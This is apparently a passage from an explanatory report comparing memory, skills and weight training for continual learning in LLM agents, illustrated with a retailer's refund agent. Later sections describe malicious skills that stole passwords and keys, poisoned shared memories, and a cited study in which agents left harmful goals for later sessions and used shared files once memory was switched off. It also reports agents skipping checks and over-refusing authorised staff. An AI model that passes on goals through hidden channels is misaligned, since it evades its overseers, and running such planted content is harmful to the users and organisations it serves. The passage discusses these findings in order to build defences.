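These results may conflict because saved text suits the facts and procedures of one environment, while training suits a general ability that the model lacks. If so, saved text should work better than training when tasks share facts, and worse when they share only a skill. Saved records did work better in Apple's four environments, which each had fixed code, apps or tables. Training worked better in the experiment on keeping rules, where each conversation combined different rules and there was little to look up. In the puzzle benchmark, which included both cases, GLM's saved programs helped only when a rule recurred, while Qwen's training helped with old and new rules alike.

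The explanation also predicts that good instructions will help only a model that can carry them out. Lenton and colleagues in effect tested this by giving both models the same guidance. GLM's saving on familiar puzzles rose to 0.74, and Qwen's stayed at 0.03.

GEPA fits the explanation less well. Following instructions looks like a general ability, yet a better prompt improved it more than training did. Qwen3-8B probably already had part of the ability but didn't use it without being told how. The explanation holds only if "lacks" means that the model fails even with the right instructions in its context.

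Two results show that weights can also hold particular facts and procedures. Training Qwen saved 0.57 on familiar puzzles, almost as much as the 0.65 saved when a program automatically stored a tested solution for each puzzle. In xarray, the adapter alone beat the records alone, although knowledge of one codebase should be well suited to storage in the context. The amount of experience also matters. Once the records of three long attempts fill the available space, training is the only one of the two methods that can still use a fourth.

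The retailer can test which case it is in without training anything. An employee writes the best note they can on mixed payments, adds it to the context by hand, and runs the agent on 50 old refunds in a copy of the payments tool. If the agent now gets them right, the model has the ability, and the retailer should work on saving and finding notes. If it still fails half of them, better memory won't help much, and the retailer needs a stronger model or training.

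### Small models and short streams

In these comparisons, all the models trained on their own work had 8 or 9 billion weights. A frontier model follows written instructions much better and lacks fewer abilities, so it would probably gain more from notes and less from training. Nobody has tested this directly, partly because the companies that make the strongest models don't let outsiders train them. Lenton and colleagues tested stronger models with memory but not with training.

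The streams were also short. Apple's environments had between 21 and 64 tasks, and the puzzle benchmark had 200 rounds, a number of cases a busy refund agent could handle in a day. Over a year, the records would overflow many times and an adapter would go through hundreds of updates. Either method could perform much worse by then. Apple's study also didn't measure whether the adapters damaged the model's other abilities.

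Every agent received a correct verdict immediately. In Apple's study, GRPO used 32 graded attempts at each task, all in fresh copies of the environment. A retailer's agent makes one attempt per customer, and the retailer may not hear about a mistake for weeks.

Training had an advantage in the puzzle experiment because Qwen learned from a stronger model, which was also given expert advice that Qwen was not. The researchers' attempts to train Qwen on its own results, without a teacher, failed. Neither Apple's study nor the puzzle benchmark gave memory and training equal computing budgets, so they measure how well the complete systems learned, not how much each learned per pound spent.

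### What each condition favours

The evidence column gives the main result behind each choice. Most rows rest on a single experiment with a small model.

| Condition | Method it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks keep using the same tools, code or data | Saved records or notes | Mirtaheri and colleagues: a gain of 20.6 points, against 8.2 for GRPO |
| The same kinds of task return with new details, and software can test the solution | One tested procedure per kind of task, saved as a skill | Lenton and colleagues: GLM saved 0.74 on familiar puzzles |
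| The model fails even with the right instructions in its context | Training, or a stronger model | Lenton and colleagues: Qwen saved 0.03 on familiar puzzles with guidance and 0.57 with training |
| New tasks need the same ability but share few facts with old ones | Training | Fallah and colleagues: 75.2% of rules kept, against 24.1% with feedback in the context |
| Saved cases make the agent skip checks | Records together with GRPO, or a harness that requires the check | Mirtaheri and colleagues: GRPO restored the checks; the harness rule is untested |
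| There are few practice tasks, but the feedback explains each failure | Rewriting the prompt or skill | Agrawal and colleagues: better results than GRPO with up to 35 times fewer attempts |
| The agent has to combine facts or use them in reverse | Facts in the context | *The Reversal Curse*: 97% to 100% in context, 0% after training |
| The type of work changes, and old abilities have to last | SDFT, in preference to one prompt that a model keeps rewriting | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*: GEPA lost nearly all its finance gain in the next stage |
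| Individual facts change often | Text that an employee can edit, with the old version removed | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*: training on changed facts gained little |

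## Sharing what one agent has learned with other agents and organisations

The refund agent's lesson about mixed payments could be useful to other agents and models. The retailer may run a second agent that arranges exchanges through the same payments tool, and next year it may replace the model behind the refund agent. Other shops buy their payment software from the same provider, so their agents might use the lesson too. Any language model can read it because it is text, but the lesson may be wrong in its new setting or contain something the new reader shouldn't see.

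### From one session to the next

An agent passes lessons to its own later sessions as notes and skills, which the harness stores and loads. The transfer fails if the agent saves nothing useful or the harness doesn't fetch the note, as often happened in the Continual-ARC puzzles.

A note passed safely from one session to another can still do harm, because the two sessions usually serve different people. Suppose a customer can't get to a post office, and an employee tells the agent to refund their faulty headphones without waiting for the return. If the agent saves "for faulty headphones, refund without a return", every later customer with faulty headphones will get a refund and keep the headphones, even if they could easily have returned them.

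*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination. In one example, a hospital employee asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. When a colleague later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent answers 2 instead of 0, with no warning.

The researchers wrote a set of such harmless conventions and paired each with up to three related tasks from another user. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could solve all of these tasks with a clean memory. With the first user's exchange in memory, its output changed in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. Because the researchers chose related tasks, these figures measure how often a misleading note affects the output once it comes up, not how often one comes up in ordinary work.

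Yang and colleagues also tried cleaning each exchange before the agent saved it. A model rewrote the record to keep the task and the facts but drop personal preferences and local definitions, and it saved nothing if it couldn't separate them. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on tasks in the messaging app Slack, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the two hospital databases. The hospital agent also stores program code, and a convention can survive in the code after the rewriter has removed it from the text. A retailer that cleans its notes should therefore also check the scripts in its skills.

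### Pooling lessons within one organisation

Agents in the same organisation can share lessons through a common store. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current software for teams of agents either shares everything, which exposes private information, or gives each agent its own store, which keeps lessons from spreading. Researchers have begun to build systems in between. *AIM* (2026) describes one from 2025, Collaborative Memory, which has a private store, a shared store, and a map of which users and agents may work together. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace shared by people with different roles. Owners control it, stewards can edit it, and viewers can use it but not change it. It keeps finished files and settings, but no transcripts.

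The memory service that Tablan and colleagues used for their bank experiments also works this way. Every agent connected to it can search the store, add a lesson, extend one, or rate one it has used. The service rejects malicious and low-value entries. If a new lesson restates an old one, the service merges them and counts the new one as supporting evidence.

In *Agent KB*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether pooled experience helps. They condensed about 7,500 question-answering and web-research tasks, and about 3,000 programming tasks, into general patterns that agents in different harnesses could use. An agent first attempts a new task. Two helper agents then search these patterns, one for an overall plan and the other for fixes to particular steps, and the agent tries again with their advice.

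On GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants, GPT-4.1's score rose from 55.15% to 61.21%, or ten more correct answers. On a set of software bugs, the share o3-mini fixed rose from 23% to 31.67%. The agent without the store made only one attempt, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt, although the helpers didn't know whether the first had been right.

### Who may read a note

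A store that serves many people has to give each of them the right notes and withhold the others. *GateMem* (2026) tests this in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households, where about 13 people on average write to one memory and ask it questions. The benchmark has 2,218 checks of three kinds, and combines them into one score:

score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

U is the share of legitimate requests the agent answers fully. A is the share of off-limits requests where it reveals protected information or fails to restrict its answer. F is the share of cases where it reveals or confirms a detail that somebody asked it to forget, or fails to reply that it has no such memory. Because the formula multiplies the three parts, an agent can't make up for leaks by being helpful. These are the office results with GPT-5.4.

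| What the agent uses | U | A | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history in its context | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| Search over past messages | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| The same search, with access rules added | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| Mem0, which extracts and stores facts | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8% |

Mem0 broke the fewest access rules, but it also answered the fewest legitimate requests. Adding access rules to the search worked well in the office but badly in the hospital, where the share of legitimate requests answered fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. The agent lost evidence that staff needed, or became too cautious and refused authorised people.

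Many of the leaks were indirect. An agent would decline to discuss a patient's file, then confirm what kind of file it was. The refund agent would make a similar mistake if it refused to give a caller someone else's address but mentioned that the parcel had gone to that person's office.

*PiSAs* (2026) measures how much a shared memory store adds to this risk. When agents had both a private and a shared store, they completed 65.5% of the work instead of 58.9% and sent each other about half as many messages. But information became visible to the wrong person in 36.5% of cases, up from 11.0%, mostly through the shared store. Instructions to respect privacy didn't remove the problem.

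Ordinary software can enforce the rules more reliably than instructions to the model can. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers traced leaks between users to searches that ran over everyone's entries. Splitting the store by user, filtering entries by owner, or checking the owner of each search result could prevent such leaks. *AIM* builds the filter into the search index, so a search on behalf of one customer can't reach another customer's private entries.

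Such filters also need testing. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service. Several of them work for the company behind it. They set up four teams of six agents. One agent in each team saved two secrets, one for its team and one for itself alone, and then all 24 agents searched for all eight secrets.

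The agent had no right to the secret in 164 of the 192 searches, but the service returned it in 72 of those 164. The searches used a company-wide key and relied on a team filter, which worked only partly. In a separate test with different notes, agents from other teams found nothing in 80 searches, so the leak rate depends heavily on the set-up.

The software also failed to check an agent's team when the agent requested a note by its identifier. It checked only that the agent belonged to the right company. The operator fixed this the next day, and 36 further attempts to read another team's notes all failed. A retailer could run a similar test by planting a harmless made-up note in one agent's private memory and having every other agent look for it.

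### Whose lesson wins

Access rules control who may write to a memory store, but a retailer also has to decide which notes become company practice. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats that decision as a separate problem. Suppose the exchanges agent misreads a supplier's email and notes that customers can't return headphones once they have opened the box. The refund and delivery agents read the note and repeat it in their own notes. All three agents now agree, but only because one of them misread an email.

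Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents that shared a memory store for six rounds. They gave the agents invented facts, some true and some false, and recorded every time an agent wrote or retrieved a claim. Another agent then answered questions using only the store. When the store held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time with each of the four models they tested, including Claude Opus 5.

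They also compared rules for admitting a claim to the store. These are the results with Claude Opus 5.

| What a claim needs | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| At least one cited source that supports it and none that contradicts it | 67% | 53% |
| Approval from a model acting as judge | 47% | 44% |
| Two independent sources | 25% | 11% |
| A fresh, authoritative source and no contradiction | 12% | 35% |

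The judge barely distinguished true claims from false ones. Requiring two independent sources kept out most false claims, but it kept out an even larger share of true ones, since many of those had only one source. Only the last rule admitted true claims at a higher rate than false ones. Under that rule, the answering agent gave false answers 6% to 9% of the time across the four models, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that admitted enough claims to answer from.

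The last rule relies on the source's label, so it can fail when the label is wrong. None of the practical rules reliably stopped a reworded falsehood that had been labelled authoritative. The last rule also got no answers right in scenarios where the agents had to combine a background fact with later information. For the retailer, the harness could attach the label automatically when a note quotes the returns policy or a response from the payments tool. If agents wrote the labels themselves, they might well mark the misread email as authoritative.

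When two agents write contradictory notes, the newer one should usually replace the older. In Margalit and colleagues' tests, MemClaw handled this correctly in all 90 cases where it had accepted both notes. But it refused 206 of the 400 notes before that stage, mostly because a filter took them for duplicates. The repetitive wording of the test notes was part of the cause, but the refund agent could have the same problem. "The return window is 30 days" and "the return window is 14 days" look almost identical to a filter that compares wording, so the service could reject the correction as a duplicate and keep the old rule.

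### Moving notes and skills to another model

Notes and skills can still be used after the model that wrote them is replaced, whereas an adapter is useless on any other model. But a model may write notes that only it can use well. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model did worse with another model's memory than with none, because the notes mixed facts about the task with shortcuts particular to the model that wrote them.

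Tablan and colleagues got better results in their own test on simulated bank customers. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 had each built a store of rules from corrected mistakes. The researchers froze both stores and let each model read the other's while it attempted the same 97 tasks.

| Model | No memory | Own memory, average of four rounds | Own memory, fourth round | Other model's finished memory |
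|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 49.5% | 31.4% |

Both models did better with the other's notes than with none. The fairest comparison is with the fourth round, when each model's own store was nearly complete. Mistral did somewhat better with Sonnet's notes than it had with its own in that round, while Sonnet did much worse with Mistral's. This gap is mostly due to how much each store contained. Sonnet had solved 49 of the tasks that Mistral never solved alone, while Mistral had solved only 7 of those that Sonnet never solved. On these tasks, each model succeeded in about 31% of its attempts when using the other's notes, though seven tasks are too few for a firm figure.

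The notes covered tasks that the agent reading them would later face, so the result doesn't show that they would help with new kinds of request. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory service.

Lenton and colleagues got a much weaker result with a smaller model. In Continual-ARC, where puzzles return with new grids, GLM-5.3 Flash played all 200 rounds and stored its notes and programs in the harness. Qwen3.5-9B then played each round with the notes and programs GLM had just before that round. On familiar puzzles, these saved Qwen 6% of its budget without expert guidance and 1% when only GLM received the guidance. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

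Qwen saved 0.34 when both models had the guidance, about half of what GLM saved with its own programs. Qwen had to know to look for a program and run it, and it didn't learn that from good notes. Even this figure is an upper limit, because GLM received its own feedback for free.

The same benchmark also tested pooling through weights. One adapter served several users at once, each with 25 puzzles of their own, and trained on all their games. On new puzzles, where GLM's notes had saved nothing measurable, the adapter saved 0.29 with one user, 0.40 with two and 0.39 with four. The rise from one user to two could come from the greater variety of puzzles or from the larger number of training games. Lenton and colleagues didn't test the notes with several users, so there is no direct comparison between the two ways of pooling. They also didn't measure whether one user's information reached another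 through the adapter.

Skills appear to transfer well between strong models and harnesses. In SkillsBench, the same files helped every combination of model and harness, though by very different amounts. In SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues improved a spreadsheet skill with an agent running in Codex, then moved it unchanged to Claude Code. The score in Claude Code rose from 22.1 without a skill to 81.8, slightly above the 80.4 they reached by improving a skill there. This is their clearest example. In smaller-scale tests, skills also kept some benefit on larger and smaller models and on a related set of mathematics problems.

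A retailer that changes models should therefore keep its skills but test them again. Running the new model on 50 past refunds, with and without the skills, would show whether it finds and follows them. If it does worse with the skills, they probably contain workarounds that the old model needed.

### Why organisations share some lessons and keep others

Organisations can exchange skills as ordinary folders because many harnesses now read the same open format. Anyone can publish a skill, and SkillsBench gives the roughly two million public ones an average quality score of only about half the maximum.

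The low average isn't surprising, since publishers get little of the benefit from testing their skills properly. The payments provider is an exception, because one accurate skill on mixed payments would help every shop that uses its tool and save its support staff from answering the same question hundreds of times. The retailer has much less reason to publish, as its competitors would be the main readers.

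Publishing can also reveal more than the author intends. A skill that tells the agent to refund items under £15 without a return would be useful to dishonest customers. Removing names and order numbers wouldn't help, because the rule itself is the sensitive information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar example from a laboratory. An agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for studying crystals and writes them into a shared guide. Colleagues who ask about the group's work can then guess at unpublished research.

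Responsibility for mistakes is another obstacle. If a free skill causes 300 wrong refunds, customers will complain to the retailer. The retailer probably couldn't recover the money from the skill's author, because common open-source licences disclaim liability. A paid supplier might accept some responsibility in a contract, and a retailer could reasonably pay for that.

Organisations could share complete trajectories, which would be more useful for training than finished skills. But some model providers hide the raw chain of thought, so a customer's records contain the actions without all the reasoning behind them. Some training methods, such as the one Lenton and colleagues used on Qwen, need a teacher whose reasoning is visible. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. A retailer that saves its own refund notes is unlikely to breach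 these terms, but a company that collected trajectories from 100 retailers to train a customer-service model for sale would have to check them first.

### A lesson that is true in one shop and false in another

The electronics retailer publishes its skill for mixed payments, which includes the line "refund each payment method separately, up to the amount the customer paid with it". A clothes shop that uses the same payments provider installs it. The clothes shop's gift cards close after one purchase.

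A customer returns a £120 coat, having paid £80 by bank card and £40 by gift card. The agent refunds each amount to the card it came from. The payments tool accepts both refunds because neither is larger than the original payment. Following the skill, the agent looks up the order again, and the two refunds add up to £120. But the customer can't spend the £40, because the gift card no longer works.

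The line combines two claims that only looked like one at the first shop.

| Claim | Electronics retailer | Clothes shop |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects a refund larger than the customer paid by that method | True | True |
| Money sent back to a gift card reaches the customer | True | False, so the agent has to issue a new card |

The first claim is about the payments tool, so it holds wherever the tool does. The second depends on how each shop runs its gift cards. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of skills, define a skill as four parts:

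S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is what the agent does, T determines when it has finished, and R is the name and format others use to call it. The electronics retailer's π was correct for its own shop, and its C didn't need to include "the gift card still works" because that was always true there. A skill's author is least likely to write down the conditions that never vary in their own organisation.

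The mistake would be easy to miss in testing. Suppose 3% of the clothes shop's 10,000 refunds a year involve a gift card, with £40 on each. Customers would lose £12,000 a year, yet a random sample of 50 past refunds would have a 22% chance of including no gift card refunds. An employee should choose the test cases by payment method, and check whether customers could spend the money, not just whether the tool accepted the refund.

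The clothes shop could also move the local facts into a separate file that its staff fill in, including what happens to gift cards after use. The skill would then include a step where the agent reads that file before it pays. The skill's author could publish the general procedure without the shop's rules, which would also ease the confidentiality problem.

### Skills and memories from untrusted sources

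A malicious skill can do much more harm than a careless one that gives wrong refunds, because skills may contain scripts that the agent runs. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into one large marketplace. They stole passwords saved in browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that let software use paid services. This count covers one campaign in one marketplace, so it doesn't show what share of all public skills are dangerous.

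The defences resemble those for any software from strangers. Jiang and colleagues discuss trust tiers, which give a skill more freedom only when there are better grounds for trusting it. They also discuss records of where a skill came from and sandboxes, which are closed environments where a script can't reach anything valuable. A sensible routine for the retailer would be to read every script before installing a skill, keep its own copy so that the author can't change it later, and treat each update as a new skill. Permission to make payments should stay with the harness, so that a skill for writing polite replies can't send money whatever its text contains.

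Shared memories carry a similar risk, because somebody may plant an entry that later agents believe. According to Ding and colleagues, planted content spreads more readily among agents that share a memory than among agents with separate ones. They also describe memory contagion, which happens without an attacker. If the model that judges past sessions is biased, its bias enters the stored records and reaches every agent that learns from them. The researchers who named memory contagion found no safe level of contamination. A judge that was slightly too generous about late returns could gradually make all the retailer's agents generous.

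Checking the content of a new entry isn't enough. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a published defence, A-MemGuard, which compares a new claim with its sources and with nearby memories. It let through between 82% and 100% of the false claims in their tests, because the cited sources did support them. A-MemGuard is meant to stop deliberate attacks, not honest agents repeating a falsehood, so it may do better in its intended role.

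One session can also influence the next without a memory feature. In one study cited in the security survey, some agents that had received harmful goals in their instructions left those goals for later agents to pursue. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some of the agents used shared files instead. A retailer has to control every place where one session can write and another can read, including folders, order comments and email drafts.

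If a bad entry gets in, the retailer needs to find everything that came from it. Margalit and colleagues had agents write 50 chains of four notes, each based on the one before, and MemClaw could trace every chain back to its start and identify the agent that wrote each note. An employee who found the misread email about headphones could use such records to remove every note that depended on it, as long as each agent had recorded what it read.

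### Sharing through weights

When an organisation trains a lesson into a model, every agent that runs on the new weights has it at once. No agent has to search for it, and a weak model doesn't have to know how to use a note, which is an advantage over the notes GLM wrote for Qwen. But an error in training reaches every agent just as quickly, while a bad note affects only the agents that load it.

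Nobody can read an adapter's millions of numbers to see what it has learned. If the electronics retailer and the clothes shop each trained an adapter on their refunds and a supplier combined them, the supplier might discover the two opposite lessons about gift cards only when the combined agent handled a gift card wrongly. With two folders of text, an employee could search for "gift card" and see the two rules side by side.

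Ownership is also simpler with text. The retailer can copy its notes to another provider if the memory service lets it export them, which is worth checking in the contract. If the retailer trained an adapter on a closed model, the provider holds both the adapter and the only model it works with.

If a customer asks a retailer to erase their data, and the agent has a text memory with good records of sources, an employee can delete the transcript and every note based on it the same day. The employee should then ask the agent about the customer to check that the deletion worked. *GateMem* tests only whether an agent stops revealing a deleted detail, and the office agents with GPT-5.4 failed in 4.5% to 14.4% of cases.

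If the retailer trained an adapter on the customer's conversation, the adapter contains no sentence that the retailer can delete. The dependable way to remove the conversation's influence is to retrain the adapter without it. At the prices in the earlier example, the computing would cost about $72, but an employee would then need about 17 hours to read through 500 test refunds before the new version could go into use. A retailer that expects regular deletion requests could avoid this by training only on invented refunds that follow the same rules.
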